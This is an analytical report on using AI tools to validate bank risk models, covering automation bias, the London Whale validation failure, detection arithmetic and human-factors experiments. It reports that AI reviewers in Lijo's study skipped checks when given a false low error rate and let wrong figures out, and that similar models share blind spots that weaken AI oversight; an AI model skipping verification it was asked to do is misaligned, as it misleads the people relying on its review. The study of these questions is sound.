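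The card-approval results are stranger, because the model scored about 99.9% for accuracy and its most influential inputs included whether applicants owned a work phone or a mobile phone. Many validators would suspect leakage, where information about the outcome has slipped into the inputs. Okpala and colleagues compared the model with a public solution and with standard automated modelling software, and both scored about as well. But a leak in the data would raise every method's score. The researchers do not raise leakage as a concern, and take the model's steady performance on distorted inputs as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

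None of this tests how well the agents find flaws. Okpala and colleagues planted no flaws in the models and had no human validators review the same models for comparison. They also did not compare the reviewing agents with an ordinary automated workflow, a comparison Ahmadi Achachlouei has since proposed. That comparison matters because a fixed script can also retrain a model, rank its inputs and distort its data. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which today's models far outperform, so newer agents may not make the same mistakes.

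The system does not issue a formal approval recommendation either, and the judge agent assesses the other agents' work, not the model. But the first three agents concluded, respectively, that the documentation followed the guide, the results were reproducible and the model was sound. A validator who read all three conclusions would in effect have received a recommendation to approve the model.

### What bankers worry about

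American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported on a survey of 230 US bank professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks. Asked which "human-centric factor" posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without approval.

These answers measure opinion, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. Nobody watched the respondents review anything, and people who defer to a machine without noticing cannot report that they do it. A bank whose staff worry a great deal about automation bias may have a serious problem, or it may have trained them well. To measure the bias itself, researchers would have to give some reviewers a wrong recommendation and compare them with reviewers who saw no recommendation.

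The ranking is also uncertain. Respondents could choose only one factor, so those who picked the skills gap may have thought automation bias almost as serious. Even in a random sample of 230 people, a seven-point lead over misaligned incentives could easily be due to chance. Automation bias and misaligned incentives also overlap, because incentives can cause automation bias. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, told American Banker that people with an incentive to hurry will probably defer to the AI.

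Duffus also took the respondents to mean that human reviewers often defer to AI and do not step in enough. That goes beyond the survey question, which asked about the greatest risk, not how often reviewers defer. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, was more careful, saying that AI output had become so good that it can feel as if the AI understands things better than people do, and that he could see how verification might slip. He is well placed to see how the bias could take hold in a bank, and his account is plausible, but it is still a prediction. The survey also covered bank professionals in general, and validators may behave differently.

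### How JPMorgan approved a flawed model

Validators can fail even when no AI is involved. In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's surplus deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The press called one of its traders the "London Whale" because the positions were so large. Shortly before the worst losses, the bank's validators approved a new risk model that made those positions look much safer. A JPMorgan task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own report in March.

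The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in twenty. Banks limit VaR to restrain their traders. The CIO's traders thought the existing model overstated their risk, and a quantitative analyst in London began building a replacement. According to the task force, the analyst had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he had asked for. He also reported to a trader, so the people whose risk the model would measure had influence over its developer.

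The new model went to the bank's Model Review Group, which JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) calls independent. In January 2012, while the group was still reviewing the model, the Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. Managers temporarily raised the firmwide limit because they expected the new model to be approved and to produce lower figures.

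On 23 January the trader told the analyst by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the message from the task force's report. The task force found some evidence that the validation group sped up its review as a result, and thought the group might have become more willing to overlook operational flaws.

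The group did notice one important flaw. The model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The reviewers called this process error-prone but approved the model on 30 January, with a plan for the CIO to automate the calculation. The task force found that the reviewers had no basis for believing the CIO could do this in time, and that nobody later checked whether it had.

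The reviewers also asked for only limited backtesting and did not analyse the results closely enough. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. According to the Senate subcommittee, the new model immediately cut the VaR of the credit portfolio by half, which ended the breach and let the CIO take on much more risk. Anyone reviewing the model should have asked about a drop that large first.

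In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank found an error in one of the spreadsheets only after that. The analyst meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave 1/5, or 20%, instead of 1/2.5, or 40%. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was. It may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways.

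The failures had different causes, and automation would help with some of them much more than others.

| Failure | Main cause | What automated tests could change |
|---|---|---|
| Little backtesting, and too little analysis of it | Thin testing | They could run the full set of backtests |
| Nobody found the formula error | Thin testing | Rebuilding the calculation from its specification would probably expose it |
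| No comparison with the old model | Deference to a more sophisticated model | They could produce the comparison, but someone would have to question it |
| Approval despite error-prone spreadsheets | Time pressure and deference to the business | Very little, since the reviewers already knew |
| No follow-up on the promised automation | Weak enforcement | They could send reminders, but someone would have to act on them |

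The third row is the closest to automation bias. No machine had recommended approval, but the reviewers relied on the model's sophistication instead of making a check they could have made. The fourth and fifth rows show a lack of standing more than a lack of knowledge. This fits a wider pattern in the CIO, where the task force found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices. In 2013 JPMorgan Chase listed improvements in model governance among its remedies.

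This is one review, and it became famous because it went badly, so it does not show how often validators miss flaws. Both reports were also written with hindsight. The approval was not the only cause of the losses, since the traders chose the positions and their managers failed to stop them. But the case does show that a formally independent validation group can find a real problem and still approve the model.

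### Time for challenge or another reason to agree

On an optimistic reading, AI could give validators the time and specific evidence that JPMorgan's reviewers lacked. A tool could have run the backtests, compared the two models and rebuilt the formula well before the end of January. The reviewers would then have had time to ask why the VaR had halved, and an impatient trader would have found a specific spreadsheet error much harder to dismiss than general unease about the method. Ancira's account of Santander UK supports this reading, though it includes no count of findings before and after the change.

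How long any extra time lasts depends on how fast the number of models grows. Suppose validations grow by 10% a year and automation cuts the work on each by 30%. The total work falls by 23% in the first year, but growth brings it back to its original level in just under four years. With a 50% cut, that takes a little over seven years. Diaz does not expect banks to shrink their validation teams, because demand on them is growing so fast. That growth also makes it likely that validators will spend the hours they save on the next model in the queue rather than on asking harder questions about the current one.

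The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business gave American Banker the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall said there is commercial pressure to report only the three minutes. A bank that had promised its managers a 50% saving in validation could achieve it most easily by having validators check less.

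On the pessimistic reading, a machine-generated recommendation would give validators one more opinion to defer to. JPMorgan's reviewers already faced an insistent trader, managers who were counting on approval and a model that seemed too advanced to need comparing with the old one. If a tool had also recommended approval, the trader could have quoted it in the next email, and the reviewers would have had a respectable reason to sign. The recommendation would have looked like a second independent opinion even if it was based on the analyst's own documentation.

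A tool can also recommend rejection, and in January 2012 that might have helped the reviewers. But much of the recommendation's force would have come from evidence such as the formula error or the unexplained fall in VaR, which the reviewers could have used without the recommendation. The London Whale case therefore supports automated tests more strongly than automated recommendations.

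## When a recommendation should weaken or strengthen review

Whether an approval recommendation reduces the number of flawed models a bank uses depends on how many flaws the AI catches and how many of the rest validators still find. The worked examples show how these two trade off, using illustrative rates and hours rather than measurements of bank validators.

### The detection formula

Consider only the flawed models that developers submit. Let u be the unaided detection rate, the share of them that validators catch with no recommendation in view. Let s be the share that the AI flags, and a the share of those flags that the validators uphold. Finally, let d be the residual detection rate, the share of the flaws missed by the AI that validators still catch after seeing its recommendation to approve. A flaw comes to light if the AI flags it and the validators agree, or if the AI misses it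 and the validators find it anyway, so

combined detection = s·a + (1 − s)·d

Suppose a bank receives 100 flawed models and its validators would catch 60 of them unaided (u = 0.60). The AI flags 80 (s = 0.80) and the validators uphold 95% of those flags (a = 0.95), so they catch 76. How many of the 20 unflagged models they also catch depends on d.

| Residual detection rate (d) | Caught among the 80 flagged | Caught among the 20 missed | Total |
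|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| 0.20 | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| 0 | 76 | 0 | 76 |

Every total is above 60, even when the validators find nothing that the AI missed. Validators who signed every recommendation without reading it would catch 80 flaws, because they would never overrule a correct flag. That is the same total as for validators who overrule a few correct flags and find four flaws that the AI missed.

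The aid does harm when combined detection falls below u, which happens when s is less than (u − d)/(a − d). This threshold is 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, when d = 0.20, and about 0.63 when d = 0. It is higher for better validators. A team that catches 90% of flaws unaided, and whose residual detection rate also drops to 0.20, needs an AI that flags more than 93% of flaws to avoid doing worse with the aid than without it.

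The formula leaves out sound models that the bank wrongly rejects, and it counts every flaw equally. If the 20 flaws that the AI misses include the most expensive ones, the bank could lose more money even with a higher total.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the same formula in terms of failures, for people who read mammograms with a computer aid that marks suspicious areas. They also showed why averages can mislead. In their invented example, readers miss 14% of the easy cancers that the aid marks and 18% of those it doesn't, so the marks make little difference. Readers miss 40% of the difficult cancers that the aid marks and 90% of those it doesn't. Nine in ten cancers are easy, yet cutting the aid's misses on them to a tenth lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same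 improvement on the difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

For the scorecard, this suggests that a bank gains little from making a tool even better at detecting a wrong weight that validators would find by replication anyway. A tool that flagged the missing district breakdown might add much more, even if it did so unreliably.

### What to compare d with

The validators' overall unaided rate, u, is the wrong baseline to compare with d when measuring automation bias, because the AI does not miss flaws at random.

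The right comparison for the residual detection rate is the share of the same AI-missed flaws that validators would have caught unaided. If the AI misses flaws that are also hard for people, unaided validators might catch 56 of the 80 flaws it flags and only 4 of the 20 it misses, for the same total of 60. A residual rate of 0.20 would then mean that the recommendation had not reduced detection of those flaws. If the AI instead misses flaws that people find easy, such as an obviously absent study, unaided validators might catch 42 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. A residual rate of 0.60 would then match u, the overall unaided rate, and look harmless, although validators had missed six flaws they would otherwise have caught. A bank can learn the unaided rate for AI-missed flaws only by having validators review some cases without the recommendation.

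In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged a set of mammograms with a computer aid's marks, and 19 others judged the same films without them. Readers with the aid caught only 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while unaided readers caught 46% of those same cancers, so the fair estimate of the loss is 25 percentage points. Unaided readers caught 68% of all the cancers in the set and 90% of those the aid had marked correctly, but using either figure as the baseline would overstate the loss, at 47 or 69 points, because the unmarked cancers were harder to detect even without the aid.

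That is still a large loss, though the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and they deliberately chose a set with many cancers that the aid missed. A validator can also run new tests on a model, which a film reader cannot do with a film. For these reasons, the 25-point figure does not apply to banks, but banks also need a matched comparison.

### Shared blind spots

Validators see only the flaws that developers have left in. If the developers also use an AI tool, it will already have exposed the flaws it is good at finding, so the remaining flaws will be harder for the validators' tool to find. How much harder they are depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes.

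Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. Two of the three work at Capital One, a US bank. If one AI model accepts false claims at a rate p₁ and another at a rate p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent. If every error of the better model is also an error of the other, they both accept 5%.

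In validation, that tenfold range decides whether the tool is worth having. Suppose developers' drafts contain 1,000 flaws. The developers' tool misses 10% and they fix the rest, so 100 flaws reach the validators. The validators' tool would miss 5% of the original 1,000, or 50. If the two tools' errors are independent, it misses 5 of the remaining 100, so s = 0.95. If the errors overlap completely, it misses 50 of them, so s = 0.50. The tool would get the same score on a vendor's benchmark in either case. But with u = 0.60 and d = 0.20, the break-even is s = 0.53, so the validators would do better without the tool if the errors overlap completely. If both lines of defence used an identical tool that always made the same errors, s would be zero. Dorothee Ancira's comparison with one analyst doing both lines' work illustrates this danger.

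Buying a model from a different vendor may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 openly available models on judging whether claims were true or false. In one set of results, based on the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the same activity. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation.

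Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a larger benefit in a task closer to validation. AI models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by another developer's model raised the share to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

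The two results are compatible. Reviewers searching a long document for many possible errors can find different things, but they have much less room to differ when making a yes-or-no judgement on a fixed claim. A bank might therefore gain more from a second tool that looks for findings than from one that gives a second opinion on approval.

A bank can partly test for shared errors without knowing the correct answer. It can ask each tool whether segment B's PDs are too low and, separately, whether they are not too low. A tool that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one. But the test won't detect an error if both tools consistently give the same wrong answer.

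### When a check is worth its cost

A validator who checks less after seeing a recommendation is not necessarily biased. The check may simply not be worth the time. If a check is certain to find any error, it saves the error rate times the loss from an escaped error, on average. It therefore pays only when

error rate > cost of the check / loss from an escaped error

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a more general rule from the theory of search. A draft contains an error with probability q, and if there is one, a person checking steadily takes κ minutes on average to find it. Repairing an error takes R minutes, and missing one causes a loss equivalent to c minutes. The first minute of checking has a probability of about q/κ of finding an error, and finding it saves c − R minutes, so that minute is worthwhile only if q is greater than κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600,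 the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, the person should check until the share of drafts with an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, which checked short briefs drafted by another AI. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Under the reviewer's instructions, looking up a figure counted as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 600. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so a full check broke even if 4.5% of briefs (27/600) contained an error.

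The reviewers behaved roughly as this rule predicts, not as the gradual version predicts. When Lijo told them the true error rate, they checked either everything or nothing in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, they checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, just above break-even, they checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more they did so in all of them.

The reviewers were also easy to mislead. When the true error rate was 30% but Lijo told them it was 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No brief did when reviewers knew the true rate. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it, so wrong figures went out only when reviewers hadn't looked up such a line. Warning reviewers to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. Many called it unverified and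 then checked nothing.

This result comes from one AI model following costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. But it shows that a reviewer who calculates correctly from a wrong error rate can let many errors through. A validator who believes a vendor's overstated accuracy figure could do the same.

Suppose a full check of a model takes a validator 40 hours, and a missed flaw causes the bank a loss equivalent to 4,000 hours. The check is worthwhile for the bank when more than 1% of the models it would cover contain such a flaw. But the validator bears only part of that loss, through blame or a smaller bonus. If their share is a tenth, the loss to them is equivalent to 400 hours, and the check is worthwhile for them only when more than 10% of the models contain such a flaw. If their share is a hundredth, the loss to them only equals the 40 hours the check takes,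 so checking never leaves them better off.

If the 100 flawed models are among 500 submissions, and the AI recommends approval for all 400 sound models and the 20 flawed ones it misses, about 4.8% of its 420 approval recommendations are wrong. Checking one takes 40 hours and saves the bank an average of 190. It saves the validator an average of only 19, so a purely self-interested validator would sign without checking. Real checks also miss some flaws. If this one finds only 60% of them, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises to about 1.7% for the bank and 17% for the validator.

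Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a mathematical model to show that this conflict can arise without bias or misjudgement. Workers weigh their own rewards and effort, and may rationally check less than their employer would like. In the model, a small difference in two workers' ability to spot errors can also lead one to do the task by hand and the other to delegate it to the AI. Two validators of almost equal skill might therefore respond to the same tool in opposite ways. The model leaves out professional pride and duty, which probably make many validators check more than self-interest requires.

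By the same arithmetic, a recommendation could strengthen review. If each reason linked to its evidence, the 40-hour check might take 10. The validator's threshold would then fall from 10% to 2.5%, below the 4.8% of approvals that are wrong, so checking would become worthwhile. A recommendation that listed the tests the tool had not run could also show the validator where to spend the time, and raise d above what unaided validators would have caught. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that machine input can sometimes make a person with limited attention try harder.

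How much work a recommendation can save validators depends on the claim they are checking. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, distinguishes outputs that take much less effort to check than to produce from judgements that take nearly as much effort to check as to make. Validators can rerun a calibration table in minutes. To check the claim that a scorecard's design suits its purpose, they would have to think through the design themselves, so the recommendation would save them little work unless they skipped that step.

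### Anchoring on the verdict

Paying for more checking will not help if the recommendation changes how validators interpret what they find. This could happen through anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards the first number or opinion they see. A validator who has already seen "approve" may open the table for segment B, see the excess defaults and put them down to a bad year. If they had seen the table first, they might have raised a finding.

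Alberdi and colleagues suspected that some of their film readers had noticed an abnormality and then reinterpreted it as harmless because the aid had not marked it. The aid was only meant to point out areas worth examining. An approval recommendation gives an explicit opinion, so it could well influence validators more.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and the participants anchored on it. They lacked a validator's training and had no means to test the algorithm, so validators could be less prone to anchoring.

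It is reasonable for a validator to move some way towards the AI's recommendation. In the example, 20% of all submissions are flawed, but only 4.8% of those the AI approves are, so an approval should make the validator less suspicious. Anchoring means shifting further than the evidence justifies. If the AI never detects missing studies, its approval should not change how strongly the validator suspects that a study is missing.

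Low effort can also occur alongside weak anchoring. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when an AI was confident, yet gave its predictions less weight than they deserved, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. Validators who behaved this way would have a low d and a low a, so they would overlook the problems the AI missed and dismiss some of the ones it found.

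### Rare flaws are easier to miss

Even validators who mean to be thorough may check less well when nearly every file they open is sound. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes, and it has been hard to reduce.

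When an AI catches most flaws, few remain in the models it approves. In the example, a validator who worked only on AI-approved models would receive a flawed file about one time in 21, instead of one in five. Some of the decline in d could therefore come from the rarity of flaws, and that part would occur even if the validator ignored the recommendation.

It is uncertain how far this applies to validation. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in older vigilance experiments watched for brief signals, while radiologists and airport screeners look at images that stay in view until they move on. A validation file also stays in view, so the screening evidence is more relevant than the older experiments. But much of a validator's work is running tests, and a script that compares actual with expected defaults gives the same answer however rare discrepancies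 are. The effect probably matters most for flaws that someone has to notice by reading, such as the missing district breakdown.

### What should happen as the AI gets better

If the AI flags more of the flaws and nothing else changes, the bank catches more of them and the validators' own contribution shrinks.

| Share flagged by the AI (s) | AI approvals that are wrong | Total caught if d = 0.60 | Total caught if d = 0 |
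|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.8% | 88 | 76 |
| 0.90 | 2.4% | 91.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.2% | 93.3 | 90.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 94.7 | 94.1 |

As the AI improves, the difference between validators who challenge well and those who add nothing falls from 12 flaws in 100 to less than one, and overruling correct flags becomes relatively more important. When the AI flags 95 of 100 flaws (s = 0.95), validators who uphold 95% of those flags reject nearly five correct ones, about as many flaws as the AI misses. Further improvement in the AI can't raise the total number of flaws caught above 95 unless validators uphold more of its flags.

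But validators are likely to change how they review when the tool improves. In Lijo's model, as long as checking is worthwhile, a person who knows the true error rate spends less time checking a better AI and lets the same share of errors through. That share falls only once the AI is good enough that the person stops checking. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

If people check everything or nothing, a more accurate AI can lower quality. Suppose a check finds 60% of flaws and is worth the validator's effort only when more than about 17% of the AI's approvals are wrong. When 18% are wrong, the validator checks, and 7.2% of the approved models go into use with a flaw. If the AI improves so that only 15% are wrong, the validator stops checking and all 15% go through. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find another way that improving the AI can make results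 worse. In their model, workers divide limited time between doing each project well and finishing more projects. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always helps. If they underrate it, the gains only come more slowly. If they overrate it, they can cut their effort so much that joint performance falls over some range of improvement. Validators with a dozen scorecards to finish in a quarter face a similar choice, and a few impressive results from a tool could lead them to overrate it.

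Ordinary performance pay does less to encourage checking as the AI's errors become rarer. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the amount needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Suppose a bank pays a bonus for each correct verdict, and a 40-hour check catches 60% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the bonus must exceed about 1,300 hours' pay to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, the bonus must exceed about 13,000 hours' pay, or more than six years' work. Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them.

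Validators could also lose the skill that u measures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a "reliability paradox", which it attributes to Singh and colleagues. In the model, people learn from the AI's failures and otherwise lose skill, so as failures become rarer, they must work a larger share of cases themselves to stay equally skilled. If learning from failures runs at ten times the rate of erosion, they must work a third of cases when the AI fails on 20% of them, and about 91% when it fails on 1%.

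The remaining errors may also be harder for a second tool to catch. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same for more accurate models, especially when they share a developer or base architecture. If this still holds for newer models, developers and validators who both buy the best available tools will increasingly miss the same errors, and s will be lower on real submissions than the tools' benchmark scores suggest.

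The AI could become good enough for the bank to stop checking its approvals. If a check takes 40 hours and a flawed approval loses 4,000, the threshold is an error rate of 1%, or s of about 0.96. But the bank has to establish the error rate first. By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 consecutive audited approvals without a flaw. A bank that audited 50 a year would need six years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the tool several times by then.

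## Controlled experiments on people who receive machine advice

Experiments with students, pilots, doctors, lenders and online workers have measured how often people catch errors in a machine's advice. The worked examples had to use an assumed value for this rate. None of the experiments described here involved bank validators, and many lack either a comparison group that worked without the advice or separate results for cases where the advice was wrong.

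### Simulated flights and the role of attention

Skitka's simulated flights had both features. On average, students with the automated aid followed about four of its six wrong instructions, but one student followed none and 23% followed all six.

The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, so too much faith in it does not explain them. The aid had announced 94% of events and given correct instructions 94% of the time, but when Skitka asked the students afterwards, they put both figures at about 82%. Lijo's AI reviewers stopped checking because they believed an error rate that was too low. Telling bank validators the tool's true error rate would therefore remove the cause of the AI reviewers' mistakes, but perhaps not the cause of the students'.

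The aid also did not free the students to do other things better. They found the session as difficult as the unaided students did, reported the same effort, and were no better at the tracking task that ran throughout. This is a reason to doubt that people automatically put the effort a machine saves them into the rest of their work, though it is weak evidence about validation, where the time saved is in days.

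Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without automation outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but Skitka's report to NASA shows that the aided students did better over all 100 events. A bank that read only the abstract might reject a tool that would help it catch more flaws.

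The same group of researchers also tested professional pilots, because students could simply be careless. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply both check more and feel more responsible. The study therefore gives only limited support to supervisors who rely on accountability to keep reviewers alert.

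The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. A validator could similarly falsely remember looking at a calibration table because a proper review normally includes one. Validators' own reports are therefore a poor measure of what they checked.

Until 2010, researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined them in one model based on attention. In this model, someone may miss a fault because they are busy with something else, even if they don't trust the machine too much. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, discuss another possibility, that people look at the right information without taking it in. If that happens in validation, a log showing that the validator opened the table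 for segment B would not prove that they noticed 45 defaults against an expected 20.

### What Goddard's review added

For a systematic review in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, mostly from medicine and aviation. Most of these studies found that decision aids improved people's performance overall, and many also found that people followed bad advice.

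Goddard pooled four medical studies that compared clinicians who received wrong computer output with clinicians who worked without it. The wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw totals, clinicians were wrong in 54% of cases with the output (231 of 427) and 42% without it (172 of 407). Most of the errors would probably have happened anyway because the cases were hard, so someone who saw only the 54% would greatly overestimate the harm.

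The pooled figure also combines two kinds of task. In three of the studies, doctors read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation, which is fairly close to receiving a recommendation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders and had no machine recommendation to follow.

In four other studies, clinicians answered questions before and after using a system. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one study, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, but clinicians abandoned a correct answer in 7% of cases. If that 7% is a share of all cases, they lost about a quarter of the answers they had originally got right. Answering before they used the system did not by itself prevent these losses. But in at least one of the four studies, the clinicians chose their own electronic sources, which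 is quite different from receiving a single recommendation.

Goddard found mixed evidence on how experience affects automation bias. People with less experience of a task were more likely to follow wrong advice, but they also gained the most from decision aids. Experience with a particular aid could make people more likely to follow its wrong advice, and in one study people monitored a system less closely as they became familiar with it. Senior validators may therefore be harder to mislead than junior ones at first, but become easier to mislead after a year with the same tool.

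### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The early experiments showed that people follow wrong advice but gave less evidence about which working conditions cause this. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested three conditions at once on 2,784 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made in earlier work. They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

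- whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95 for the task

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

Participants who had to supply the correct figure accepted more suggestions, both wrong and correct, and the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Their simple accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66% for those without the requirement), but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

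The steady accuracy should not reassure a bank, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Accepting a wrong suggestion is like approving a flawed model, which caused a loss equivalent to 4,000 hours in the earlier example, while rejecting a correct suggestion is like raising an unfounded finding, which may take up a few days of the developers' time.

Accuracy is even less informative when flaws are rare. Suppose the extra work makes people accept 3% more of the wrong suggestions and reject 9% fewer of the correct ones, counted in percentage points. With four wrong suggestions in seven, accuracy rises by about two points. If only 4.8% of suggestions are wrong, as in the worked example of AI approvals, it rises by more than eight. The validators would look much more accurate while missing more flaws. (These changes are invented, but they fit the two-point rise that Beck and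 colleagues measured.)

The same imbalance is stronger in validation. A validator who agrees with a recommendation to approve can adopt its reasons, while one who disagrees has to document the defect, show evidence, justify its severity and defend the finding to developers who want their model approved. Disagreeing in the experiment meant typing one number. A written case takes hours or days, so it could discourage disagreement more, although raising findings is a validator's job and good ones bring professional credit. Beck and colleagues raise a similar question about loan officers who must document why they reject an AI's credit recommendation, but they did not test it.

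Participants were best at catching simple mistakes. They caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. Most had no specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, so validators should do better on conceptual problems in their own field. But a validation tool is also likely to catch simple mistakes, such as a wrong weight in the deployed scorecard. The errors left for validators would then mostly be the kind that participants found hardest.

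Participants who began with three wrong suggestions treated the later ones in much the same way as those who began with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have already had firm views about AI or judged each suggestion separately. Participants may also have failed to learn from wrong suggestions because nobody told them which ones were wrong. Feedback to validators can take years to arrive.

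Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a seemingly unrelated survey. Those who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers did not assign scepticism at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, a bank that has its keenest AI users review a tool's recommendations might be choosing the people least likely to notice the tool's errors.

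The bonus had no consistent effect, but this was a weak test of incentives. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning 75 pence, so their expected bonus was 7.5 pence. Bank bonuses are far larger, and a validator's promotion may depend on how colleagues see their work.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Participants scored, on average, only about ten points higher than the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting all seven suggestions without reading them.

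### Lenders and recruiters with a discriminatory adviser

The participants who most resemble bank staff took part in an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources, to find out whether human oversight prevents discrimination.

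The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received a small sum, invested it at a profit and decided how much to give back to the lender. For the hiring task, they did timed arithmetic. The researchers used these results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

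Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one. The banking professionals' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had given back, so bad choices cost them money. The researchers told them which kind of model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

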